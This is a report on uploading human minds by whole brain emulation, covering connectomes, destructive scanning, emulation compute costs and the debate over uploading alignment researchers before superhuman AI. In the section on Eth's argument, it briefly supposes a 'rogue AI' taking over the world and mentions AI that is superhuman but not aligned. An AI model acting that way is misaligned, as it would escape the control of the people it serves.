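# Uploading human minds with the help of superhuman AI

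## What uploading a mind means and what superhuman AI would add

Uploading means making a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, with the aim of continuing that person's mind. If it worked, the emulation would have the person's memories, skills and temperament, and would go on learning. Nobody has uploaded a person or any other animal. Science fiction and a few preliminary studies had explored the idea before Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) treated it as an engineering problem in *Whole Brain Emulation*, which followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford. Their plan is to scan a brain's structure in detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way.

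Whole brain emulation is a broader term than uploading. It covers any computer model of an entire brain that reproduces the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, whether or not it models a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom rank a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn, below an "individual" emulation, which resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. Uploading needs at least an individual emulation, and a generic one may come well before that. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic because no single brain will yield enough data, so researchers will pool data from many.

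### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

The brain processes information mainly through neurons, cells with long branching fibres. A neuron collects signals from other neurons, and when enough of them arrive close together, it fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, it triggers the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. A neuron can connect to thousands of others. Synapses vary in strength, and their strengths change with experience, which is a large part of how a brain learns.

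A connectome is the complete map of a brain's neurons and the synapses that connect them. Much of what makes one brain different from another is probably in this map. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates that a human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and that describing each one (what it connects, where it sits, how strong it is) might take 100 bits, or about two petabytes in total. Describing the properties of the neurons themselves, at 1,000 bits each, would add less than one percent. Estimates like these, which were made with the help of the AI model Claude, are accurate to an order of magnitude at best, but the difference is large enough to explain why so much of the field's effort goes into mapping the wiring.

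### From a living person to a running emulation

The route begins while the person is alive. Researchers record the activity of neurons, either with implanted electrodes or by making active neurons glow under a microscope. They later use the recordings to help set the model's adjustable numbers and to check the finished model. But Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, found that nobody had yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing single neurons. In people, single-neuron recordings come only from clinical settings and sample very small volumes. This step would therefore probably contribute little to a human upload. Modellers would have to infer how most neurons behave from their connections and molecules, using rules that researchers had worked out in smaller animals.

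The scan comes after death. Technicians preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, cut the brain into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and photograph every section with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and follows each neuron from one section to the next to map the wiring. The software sometimes splits one neuron into fragments or merges two into one, and people correct these mistakes in a step called proofreading.

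To turn a connectome into a working model, researchers give each neuron a formula that converts its inputs into spikes. The formula contains adjustable numbers, such as how quickly the neuron recovers after firing or how strong a given synapse is. Even a simple digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these numbers, by Schons' count, and a detailed one can have millions. Researchers fit the model by adjusting these numbers until the digital neurons behave like the recorded ones. The model also needs rules for how synapses change with experience. Without them, the emulation could react but not learn.

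The model then needs a physical or virtual body, because brains depend on a steady stream of sights, sounds and bodily signals, including hormones, and their output is largely movement. Sandberg and Bostrom explicitly assumed that modelling the brain and some parts of the body would be enough for accurate behaviour. Once the emulation is running, researchers can compare it with recordings they didn't use to fit the model, and with how the original behaved. Any mismatch means the model is missing something.

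Different laboratories have carried out parts of this sequence. Neuroscience News' *World's Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue* describes the early steps in a single mouse. Scientists at Baylor College of Medicine recorded activity in a cubic millimetre of its visual cortex while it watched film clips. A team at the Allen Institute then cut the same tissue into more than 25,000 layers and imaged them, and a Princeton team used AI to reconstruct the neurons. The resulting map contains more than half a billion connections (Princeton University, 2025).

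The later steps have gone furthest in the fruit fly. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model based on the fly's complete wiring diagram and fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons. As Schons recounts, the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced a single act of feeding and grooming. The group kept most of the virtual brain silent during the test to prevent interference, and the model could not fly, court or learn.

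None of these steps requires anyone to understand how a brain produces thought. Sandberg and Bostrom called this an important hypothesis. If researchers had a good enough inventory of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, thought should emerge in the copy as it does in the original. Researchers would still need to know which details to collect, and enough about behaviour to test the result.

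### Why the scan destroys the brain

The obstacle is the size of synapses, which take a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres to tell apart, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Functional MRI, which hospitals use to image activity in living brains, resolves about 100 micrometres, several thousand times too coarse. The best light microscopy in living tissue resolves about one micrometre, but only to a depth of about a millimetre, because brain tissue scatters light.

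Every method with enough resolution to show synapses works on dead tissue. Electron microscopy needs very thin slices. Expansion microscopy, the main alternative, soaks the tissue in a gel and swells it until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope. X-ray techniques may eventually make slicing unnecessary, but they too use chemically fixed tissue, and at the necessary resolution they have so far imaged only pieces a few tens of micrometres across.

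The memo's author doubts that even a much cleverer scientist could find a way round this, because petabytes of detail would have to leave a living brain through some physical channel, and no known channel could carry that much without damaging the tissue. The author admits to not having looked very hard for exceptions. An appendix to Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap covers non-destructive scanning and the gradual replacement of a living brain's neurons with artificial ones, but neither exists in any usable form. With existing methods, anyone who wants to be uploaded must either be dead already or die in the process, and if the scan misses something important, there is no brain left to scan again. Whether the emulation would be the same person is a separate, philosophical question.

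### Simulation and emulation

A computer can imitate a person without containing anything like that person's brain, and much confusion about uploading comes from treating such an imitation as a copy of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed a distinction from computer science between simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, and emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes at some suitable level of description.

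Sandberg and Bostrom also gave a stricter definition. Suppose a system in state x(t) at time t receives input I and moves to its next state by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). An observer sees an output that depends on the state, O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system with its own states and rule F simulates the first if, starting from a closely matching state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. Taken literally, this definition would rule out emulating any brain, because brains are probably chaotic, so tiny initial differences would grow until the two systems behaved differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a softer standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own random noise. The emulation would then differ from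 the original brain about as much as that brain's behaviour might have varied anyway because of the noise.

Zanichelli and colleagues kept the distinction and illustrated it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the diarist's style and repeat their opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory from the stored trace or report that there was none.

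A diary contains very little information. A million words of text come to a few megabytes, compared with the petabytes in the estimate above, and a great many different brains could have written the same pages. Letters, recordings and years of messages would supply some of what is missing, and might produce an imitation that the diarist's friends found hard to tell from the real person. But all of these records are the brain's output and don't show what produced it, and the imitation is most likely to go wrong in situations unlike any in the record.

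A model can also have as many neurons as a human brain without emulating one. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. Schons points out that they had to guess the connections between neurons from an MRI scan, and gave each neuron several times fewer synapses than a real one has. The model's wiring therefore did not match that of any actual brain.

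It is still unknown how much biological detail an emulation needs. The approach assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation, meaning that below some level, fine detail can be replaced by a summary of its effects without changing what happens above that level. Computers have this property, since one can emulate an old machine's logic without modelling the currents in its circuits, but turbulent fluids do not. If brains also lacked it, whole brain emulation would be infeasible. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, most participants guessed that the cut-off lies somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside each part of a cell. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still listed the necessary level of detail among the field's central unresolved questions. They also treat faithfulness, meaning how closely an emulation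 matches the brain it came from, as a separate quantity, so a model can be built in the right way and still be a poor copy.

### Four brains, from worm to human

Neuroscientists measure progress against a few animals. Each of the four below has several hundred times as many neurons as the one before, except humans, who have about 1,200 times as many as mice.

| Species | Neurons | Mapped at synapse resolution by late 2026 |
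|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | The whole nervous system, in about ten individuals |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 in the brain | The whole brain and nerve cord, in both sexes |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2 percent of the brain, with only partial proofreading |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, 0.00007 percent of the brain |

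The fly count comes from the first complete map of an adult female's brain, finished in 2024. In September 2026, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male's brain together with its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. With over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, it was the largest finished map of any animal. A map of the larval zebrafish, which would be the first of a whole vertebrate brain, still needed full proofreading. Zanichelli and colleagues reported that reviewers had fully proofread 104 neurons out of roughly 16,000 cells in the human sample.

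The worm shows that a complete map can be far from a working brain, so the table should not be read as a measure of progress. The worm's wiring diagram dates from 1986, but *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) notes that researchers have only recently begun to achieve a whole-brain simulation of it, after years of failed attempts. The best current model crawls plausibly but cannot learn, and it does not represent any particular worm. Part of the reason is that a worm twists and swings its head as it moves, so even the best recordings, according to Schons, catch about half its neurons, and those come from worms that are held still. He takes this as a sign that small animals can be awkward to measure, and he is probably right that the failures with the worm do not mean larger projects will fail.

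### Where superhuman AI comes in

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned artificial intelligence as a technology that might overtake brain emulation, and this report considers the scenario in which it does. Superhuman AI means AI that does nearly all intellectual work, including scientific research, better than the best human experts. Aligned AI means AI that reliably acts as the people it serves would want on reflection, and does not deceive them. An AI system could be superhuman without being aligned, and much depends on whether the AI that works on uploading is both.

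In this scenario, superhuman AI arrives while human uploading is still out of reach. It then takes over much of the neuroscience: tracing neurons, designing experiments, working out how neurons respond and change, and writing the software that runs the model. Uploading becomes possible later as a result of this work. AI already does some of this on a modest scale. PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing system from Google, cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80, according to Schons. Fixing, cutting and imaging the brain tissue would still be physical work, however good the AI directing it.

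If events happen in that order, when would uploading follow? Could anyone trust an emulation that AI built using science no human had worked out? Someone would also have to control the equipment and decide who may use it and on what terms. And if AI were already better than people at nearly all intellectual work, what purpose would uploading still serve?

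## Why uploading is now expected to come after superhuman AI

For roughly a decade after Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, people who wrote about the long-term future of AI took whole brain emulation seriously as a possible first route to human-level machine intelligence. It seemed to avoid the hardest problem, which was that nobody knew how to write an intelligent program. Evolution had already produced intelligent brains, and engineers might be able to copy one without understanding how it worked.

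### A rival route to machine intelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered five routes to an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every domain: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement of human minds, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), a discussion guide to the book, the case for emulation was that the necessary scanners, software and computers all looked attainable through steady improvement, very roughly by mid-century.

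AI researchers disagreed about whether whole brain emulation would contribute much to human-level AI. In a survey run in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked which research approaches might contribute most to machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose as many approaches as they liked. Of the 72 respondents who had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work, 46 percent chose whole brain emulation. None of the 29 respondents from among the 100 most cited authors in AI chose it. Across all 170 respondents, 29 percent chose it, while about 40 percent chose artificial neural networks, the approach behind today's AI.

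The 46 percent figure probably overstates how common the view was even then, because Müller and Bostrom had organised one of the conferences and hosted the other. They also asked only what might contribute to human-level AI, rather than what would achieve it first. But emulation clearly appealed much more to people pursuing general AI directly than to the field's most cited researchers.

*The Age of Em* (2016), by the economist Robin Hanson, is the most detailed account of a world in which emulation came first. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) summarises the argument. Once renting an emulated worker costs less than paying a biological one, firms copy the most profitable emulations repeatedly, until emulations do almost all the work. Hanson thought emulations might generally think about 1,000 times faster than people, and sometimes a million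 times faster. The scenario only works if emulation arrives long before any other kind of human-level AI, and the emulations don't build such an AI before the new economy settles down.

Eth compared the safety of three routes. Programmers could design an AI from scratch, borrow some principles from the brain (neuromorphic AI), or emulate a particular person. Eth agreed with Bostrom that neuromorphic AI would be the worst. It would be messy and hard to align, like a brain, but would lack the compassion and other values that an emulated person would have.

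They disagreed about the other two. Bostrom argued that AI designed from scratch would eventually be more powerful than any emulation, because the brain's architecture limits what an emulation can become. Humanity would therefore have to face the dangerous transition to such AI sooner or later, and building emulations first would only add another transition. Eth replied that emulations would make the later transition safer. Fast-thinking copies of able and decent people could work on AI safety, and psychologists already know something about how to screen human minds. An emulation that turned out badly would also be less dangerous than a rogue AI, since the world already held seven billion human-level minds and none had taken it over. Eth conceded that Hanson's economy might undo these advantages. Employers would copy the most profitable people, who might not be the most ethical, and fierce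 competition could push firms to neglect safeguards.

Bostrom also worried that research on emulation might produce neuromorphic AI before it produced an emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that solving the whole problem would be great but solving 5 to 95 percent of it would be quite bad, and that a project that makes progress will most likely stop in that range. This worry now looks less serious. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day, because neuroscience now contributes so little to progress in AI.

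### Uploading alignment researchers

By 2023 the safety case for uploading had narrowed to uploading AI alignment researchers and running them faster than real time, in the hope that they could solve alignment before anyone built an AI that required the solution. David Dalrymple, a researcher better known as davidad, gave a ten-minute talk on what he called the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding. He then discussed the plan in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), an online dialogue with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and an organiser who writes as jacobjacob.

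Under the plan, technicians would image a preserved brain finely enough to see every synapse, and would label the membrane proteins that shape each neuron's electrical signals. Researchers would learn to predict the activity of living tissue from such images by experimenting on small lumps of lab-grown human brain tissue. By davidad's estimate, scanning one brain in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes and cost $120 billion. He thought there was about a 70 percent chance that labelling the proteins would be a serious obstacle.

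The organiser compared the plan with OpenAI's plan at the time to build an automated alignment researcher. An upload might be easier to trust than a language model, because it would start out with human values. Another participant added that when human minds fail, they usually fail in ways that other humans recognise. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* questions this, because researchers can look inside a language model far more easily than inside a brain, and will have put far more work into aligning and testing the model. Drugs and small genetic differences noticeably change how people think, so an emulation with comparable errors might be "effectively drunk or insane". Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in such strange circumstances.

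The most damaging objection came from the comments, and davidad agreed with it. He wrote that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be frozen, meaning unable to learn or form memories. One commenter argued that this removes most of people's advantage over GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. A frozen copy of the physicist Edward Witten would know far more string theory than GPT-4 did, but it couldn't write a groundbreaking paper, because that takes weeks of building on newly acquired knowledge. The organiser countered that a maths olympiad medallist frozen at the door of the exam room might still do well by recombining what they already knew. Whether that would be enough for alignment research depends on whether people can break the research into small pieces that nobody needs to remember afterwards, and davidad wasn't sure. AI has become much better since GPT-4, particularly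 at short, self-contained problems, so a frozen upload would add much less today than it might have in 2023.

Other commenters doubted that uploads would help even if they could learn. One guessed that a community of ordinary alignment researchers, given a hundred years to work, would settle on a plausible but wrong answer. Another expected few volunteers for a procedure that destroys the brain, and thought that any volunteers might be fanatics. The organiser answered that sane people have gone to war and climbed mountains despite terrible odds, and a third commenter pointed out that people who are already dying have little to lose. The commenter who expected few volunteers also raised an objection that is harder to answer, which is that anyone with the computing power and understanding of brains that uploading requires could probably use them to build powerful AI sooner. By the time of the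 discussion, davidad had stopped pursuing uploading, partly because he didn't think it would save the world even if the emulations could learn.

### Why emulation would come too late

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, makes the most thorough case against relying on emulations during the arrival of advanced AI, on the grounds that they will come too late and cost too much to run.

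The first is mostly a comparison of dates. The memo *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that Sandberg's median forecast for whole brain emulation was 2064. Schons, whom the memo quotes, is more optimistic. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. The memo's author points out that even the human emulation would probably be a frozen emulation of a generic brain, which falls well short of an upload. The author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10.

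Spending on the scale of AI would bring brain emulation forward, but such spending is unlikely before AGI arrives, according to the memo. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and the memo puts the field's funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI receives hundreds of billions. A field this small also couldn't absorb a sudden billion dollars, because training people and building laboratories takes years. AGI could do much of the remaining science itself, but the physical work would still take at least about six months, and quite possibly more than a year.

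### What it would cost to run an emulation

The second argument would apply even if emulations arrived in time. The memo's calculation uses the more realistic of two reference models from Zanichelli and colleagues, which divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and lets each synapse strengthen or weaken briefly with use. Running a human-sized version in real time takes 1.4 × 10^19 arithmetic operations per second, 98 percent of them on synapses. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, can do about 6.7 × 10^13 operations per second on this kind of work. It runs AI much faster, but only because it has special circuits for multiplying dense tables of numbers, which a brain model can't use. One emulation would therefore need about 200,000 chips.

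A straightforward program that updated every synapse 10,000 times a second would need even more chips, between 400,000 and a million, because they would spend most of their time fetching data. But neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so more than 99.9 percent of those updates would happen when no spike had arrived. A better program would update a synapse only when a spike reached it. This is expected to make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster, and less precise arithmetic to double the speed again. Long-term learning, which the reference model leaves out, roughly doubles the work. After these adjustments, the requirement falls to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 operations per second, which perhaps 5,000 to 15,000 chips could perform.

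The main limit is memory. The chips have to hold the state of every synapse, active or not, which takes 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so this would require about 40,000 to 60,000 chips. The author's central estimate is 20,000, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000. Since 20,000 chips hold only 1.6 petabytes, that estimate depends on shrinking the stored state by about half or more, mainly by deleting the weakest synapses. The author admits that the savings from such techniques are not well grounded. Deletions that might be harmless in a generic model could also remove some of an uploaded person's memories.

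Renting 20,000 chips at $2 per chip-hour costs $40,000 an hour. The table below applies the memo's early-2026 prices to a 2,000-word document that would take a senior professional three hours to write.

| Who writes it | Cost |
|---|---|
| A senior professional at $200 an hour | $600 |
| An emulation running at human speed | $120,000 |
| An emulation running at five times human speed | $24,000 |
| A leading AI model, at $10–30 per million tokens of output | 3–9 cents |

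An AI that reasons at length before writing would cost more, but even a hundredfold increase would bring the cost to only $3 to $9. The same 20,000 chips could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading model at once. If chip prices fell a hundredfold, an hour of emulated work could cost as little as $80, which would help emulations compete with people but not with AI, because AI would get cheaper too.

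The fivefold limit on speed comes from the need to keep the chips in step. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and every chip must finish one step before any can begin the next. To run at N times human speed, the chips must finish each step's calculations and communication within 100/N microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates about 4.3 million neurons, and the neuron calculations alone take about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the synapses and for communication. At ten times, it lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the neuron calculations. Hanson's factor of 1,000 would leave a tenth of a microsecond, far less than a signal takes to cross the network and return. Hanson was describing a mature technology, and future hardware may be much better suited to emulation. But Eth's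 argument for building emulations first relied heavily on their speed, and the earliest ones would not be much faster than humans.

Like the memo's other figures, these are rough estimates made with Claude's help. The main conclusion agrees with Zanichelli and colleagues, who also found that memory and the connections between chips now limit large brain simulations more than processing power does. But they call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. They cite the 2008 roadmap, whose estimates range from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, and from 5 × 10^15 to about 10^28 bits of storage. Even the lowest storage figure, about 600 terabytes, would fill nearly 8,000 H100s, so the memo's cheapest case is probably not a large overestimate. No foreseeable computer could meet the highest estimates. Neither these estimates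 nor the memo's hourly price includes the cost of fitting the model to data before it can run. The real cost is therefore more likely to be well above $40,000 an hour than well below it.

### Compressing an emulation

Distillation, or training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation and then running that network instead, might greatly reduce the computation needed. The memo cites researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 operations per second might be enough to match the brain's cognitive work. That is several hundred times less than the detailed simulation needs, even after the adjustments above.

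How well distillation works would depend on what data the smaller network can learn from. If the brain divides neatly into regions, each region's spikes could serve as training data, and the process might be quick and fairly cheap. A network that could learn only from behaviour would get far less information per hour. The memo's author guesses that developers could distil a person's next few seconds of behaviour at a reasonable cost, but is much less confident about distilling how a person's beliefs and memories develop over years. To learn that, the network might need examples from an emulation that had lived through those years. Putting an emulated person through years of experience to produce training data would raise serious moral problems.

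A distilled network would also be only a simulation, in the sense used earlier. In the 2023 dialogue, Thiergart worried that a related kind of network, trained directly on recordings of brain activity, might give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. For someone who wants to go on living as an upload, this could make uploading pointless. An employer might not mind, but would have little reason to choose a distilled human over an AI designed for the job. Evolution built the brain under tight physical constraints, and much of it does things unrelated to abstract thought, whereas the designed AI would have neither drawback.

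### If AI development stopped

Both arguments assume that AI keeps advancing. If governments instead agreed to a worldwide moratorium before AI became too dangerous, and kept it long enough for researchers to build emulations, researchers could copy trusted people and put the copies to work on alignment while AI was not advancing. The memo describes this as the best case for investing in emulation now, and includes a simple model to test it.

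Let h be the chance that the moratorium collapses in any given month, and T the number of months it takes to build an emulation once the moratorium begins. Earlier research shortens this time by Δ months. The head start matters only if the moratorium lasts long enough to finish the emulation with it but not without it. For small Δ, the probability of that is about hΔe^(−hT). The probability is low if the moratorium is so stable that it would last long enough anyway, or so fragile that it would collapse too soon even with the head start. It is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT), or about 0.37Δ/T.

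The author takes T to be 12 months and estimates that $100 million spent now would save about 0.3 months, since AGI would redo most of the earlier work. This gives 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percent, which the author lowers to 0.3 percent because the moratorium is unlikely to have exactly the stability at which a head start matters most. The author then assumes a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful for safety and, if they would be, a 10 percent chance that countries could agree on a moratorium. If emulations would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points in such a world, the $100 million would reduce the overall risk by about three in a million.

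The formula depends only on the ratio of Δ to T. The benefit is at most about 37 percent of the fraction of building time that earlier work saves, so a 10 percent benefit would require saving more than a quarter of that time. Saving that much isn't absurd if the moratorium begins early. The author's figure of 12 months assumes that AGI does the science. If the moratorium stopped AI before that point, human researchers would have to do much more of the science, T could be many years, and work done beforehand would be harder to replace.

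The formula also measures the value of a head start, which is different from the value of having emulations. A moratorium with a one-in-twelve chance of collapsing each month has a 37 percent chance of lasting a year, while one that lasts five years on average has an 82 percent chance of lasting that long. With the longer moratorium, lateness would be much less of a problem, but emulations would still be expensive. According to the memo's forecast, the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. One percent of them could run 20 emulations, which at five times human speed would do the thinking of about 100 people. A government that had managed to stop AI development worldwide could hire 100 more people instead. Emulations would be worth their price only if a few particular people were so much better or more trustworthy than everyone else that copying them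 made a difference, or if the moratorium lasted long enough for computing to become far cheaper.

### Those who still want to be early

A few groups are trying to build emulations soon anyway. The best known is Eon Systems, a San Francisco company whose advisers include Hanson and Sandberg. The company states its purpose in *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, which assumes that superintelligence is coming. An emulation built for that world doesn't have to do anyone's job more cheaply than an AI.

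The company's schedule is harder to defend. It wants to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years. The journalist Robert Hart called this timeline "ambitious", which understates the difficulty. Schons expects a mouse in the 2030s, and only if a smaller animal works first. In M2now's *Flies In The Machine*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, argues that the company's virtual fly shows how much behaviour wiring alone can explain, which would make full emulation easier. The memo's author is wary of relying on wiring, because a complete map of a mouse brain would be useful later only if it happened to record the right molecules, and nobody will know which those are until someone has a working model.

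There is a better case for starting with smaller brains. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that researchers could emulate animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies, bees and small fish, within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most. Doing so would show how much data a model needs and which parts of the brain it can leave out, which researchers will need to know before they scan a human brain.

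## Scanning a whole human brain

A scan for uploading has to resolve structures about 15 nanometres wide throughout a human brain, which has a volume of about 1.2 litres. The work has a physical part (preserving, cutting, staining and imaging the tissue) and a computational part (aligning the images, tracing the neurons and correcting mistakes). Until recently the computational part cost far more, because people corrected the mistakes. AI is quickly taking over the computational part, which will leave the physical work as the main expense.

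### Preserving and cutting the tissue

The first step is fixation, in which technicians pump chemicals such as formaldehyde through the blood vessels. These chemicals bind proteins to one another so that the tissue stops decaying and keeps its shape. This is quick in a mouse. *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*, which traced single neurons through whole mouse brains, pumped 60 millilitres of saline and fixative through each anaesthetised animal in about seven minutes, then left the brain to soak for another 15 to 20 hours.

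Fixative has to reach the tissue of a human brain through the blood vessels, because soaking the brain from the outside would be far too slow. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so a chemical that takes one minute to penetrate a tenth of a millimetre needs 100 minutes for a millimetre and about a week for a centimetre. A blocked vessel could leave a whole region to decay before any fixative reached it. AI could check the tissue for damage and find better chemicals and pumping schedules, but it would have to test these on real brains.

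For electron microscopy, a machine then shaves the tissue into sections about 30 nanometres thick. A human brain measures roughly 140 by 167 by 93 millimetres, which is far too wide for existing machines to cut this thinly, so technicians would first divide it into blocks. Blocks a millimetre on each side would number 1.2 million, and each would yield about 33,000 sections. The thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide, so where one runs parallel to the cut, a stretch of it may lie within two or three sections. If those sections tear or go missing, that stretch is damaged or lost too. Zanichelli and colleagues add that cutting smooth slabs a millimetre thick gets harder as brains get bigger. Robots guided by AI could probably cut more reliably than people and notice a failing blade sooner, but they would still have to make every cut.

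### Staining and swelling

Brain tissue shows very little contrast under an electron microscope, so technicians soak it in heavy metals such as osmium before making the thinnest cuts. The metals bind to membranes and make the outline of every cell visible.

In expansion microscopy, according to *Nanoscale Imaging of Biological Tissues*, technicians first attach the molecules of interest, or fluorescent labels for them, to a gel that forms throughout the tissue. They then break down the tissue's rigid structure with enzymes or harsh chemicals and add water. The gel swells to four to five times its original size in every direction, carrying the attached molecules with it, so a light microscope that could resolve about 300 nanometres can in effect resolve 70. Repeating the process with further gels increases the expansion to 16 times or more, which is enough to show synapses.

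Most of this time is spent waiting. In *Dendritic shaft constrictions shape synaptic integration in neurons*, researchers left brains in fixative for at least 24 hours, cut slices no thicker than a fifth of a millimetre, soaked them for another 24 hours in the chemical that anchors molecules to the gel, and then left them overnight in the gel solution. A protocol with several rounds of swelling takes four or five days. Technicians can process many blocks at once, so the waiting adds only days to the scan. But at a rough estimate of an hour and a half of handling per cubic-millimetre block, a human brain would take 1.8 million hours of work, or about 1,000 people working full-time for a year. Robots could do this work, but they would have to be built first.

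Swelling a brain 16 times in every direction multiplies its volume by about 4,000, to roughly five cubic metres of gel. *Thousandfold Expansion Microscopy* (Del Valle Batalla, 2026) describes a method that expands small samples more than 1,000 times in every direction and might show parts of single proteins. A whole brain expanded that far would fill 1.2 million cubic metres, or nearly 500 Olympic swimming pools. The method could still help researchers learn which molecules matter before they scan a person.

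### How the number of microscopes sets the duration

A scope-year is the amount of tissue one microscope can image in a year. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones and can image 3.6 billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second in bursts. Changing samples, maintenance and other interruptions reduce the average to between 100 and 200 million. A mouse brain has about 500 cubic millimetres of tissue, or 5 × 10^17 voxels that are 10 nanometres on each side. At 200 million voxels a second, one microscope would need 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 80 years, to image it. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so it would take about 190,000 scope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite another estimate, that finishing a human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. That is 300,000 scope-years, which is reasonably close.

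AI could help by narrowing the gap between a microscope's burst speed and its average speed. A microscope that never paused would be 18 times as fast as one averaging 200 million voxels a second, and would reduce the total to about 11,000 scope-years. No real microscope will run without pauses, but robots that changed samples quickly could recover part of the lost time.

Expansion microscopy currently needs more microscopes, though much cheaper ones. LICONN, the leading method for tracing neurons in expanded tissue, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain in 6.5 hours on a standard light microscope. One microscope could run about 1,350 such sessions a year, covering about 1.35 cubic millimetres. A human brain has a volume of 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so scanning it would take about 900,000 microscope-years.

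LICONN is slow because of its optics, not its chemistry. *Expansion-assisted selective plane illumination microscopy for nanoscale imaging of centimeter-scale tissues* (Glaser, Chandrashekar et al., 2025) describes a faster microscope, which lights up one thin sheet of expanded tissue at a time and photographs the whole sheet at once. It collects voxels about 56 times as fast as the LICONN set-up, so imaging a human brain would take about 16,000 scope-years. But the microscope does not yet resolve enough detail to trace every neuron, and nobody has combined its speed with LICONN's resolution.

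The duration of the imaging is the number of scope-years divided by the number of microscopes.

| Method | Scope-years | Microscopes to finish in ten years | In one year | In one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | 19,000 | 190,000 | 2.3 million |
| Expansion, LICONN at today's speed | 900,000 | 90,000 | 900,000 | 11 million |
| Expansion with faster optics | 16,000 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 190,000 |

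Electron microscopes of this kind cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, so buying 19,000 of them would cost between $10 billion and $190 billion. Maintenance could cost as much again within five years. The faster light microscopes cost about $175,000 to $250,000 each, so the 16,000 needed for a one-year scan would cost $3 billion to $4 billion. Manufacturers worldwide make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so somebody would first have to build the factories. These estimates could easily change. The plan davidad described in 2023 assumed 600,000 microscopes running for ten years, or 6 million scope-years, which is several hundred times the lowest figure in the table.

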